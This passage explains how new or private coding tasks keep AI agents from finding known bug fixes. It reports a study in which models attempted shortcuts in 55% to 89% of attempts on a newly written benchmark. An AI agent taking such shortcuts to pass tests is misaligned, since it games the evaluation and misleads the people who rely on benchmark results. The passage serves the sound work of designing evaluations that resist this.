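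New or private tasks can keep the agent from finding a known fix without restricting what it can do. A model can't recall the fix for a recent public bug until it has trained on it, but the fix is on the web as soon as the maintainers merge it. Private repositories avoid both problems while they stay private, as do tasks that experts write from scratch. Under the ordinary prompt, the models in the study by Ludwig and colleagues still tried shortcuts in 55% to 89% of attempts on DeepSWE, the benchmark of newly written features, but shortcuts contributed to passes in at most 8%. However, such tasks are scarce. Surge AI trained on 1,700 expert-written tasks, while SWE-Universe built 807,693 tasks from public pull requests.
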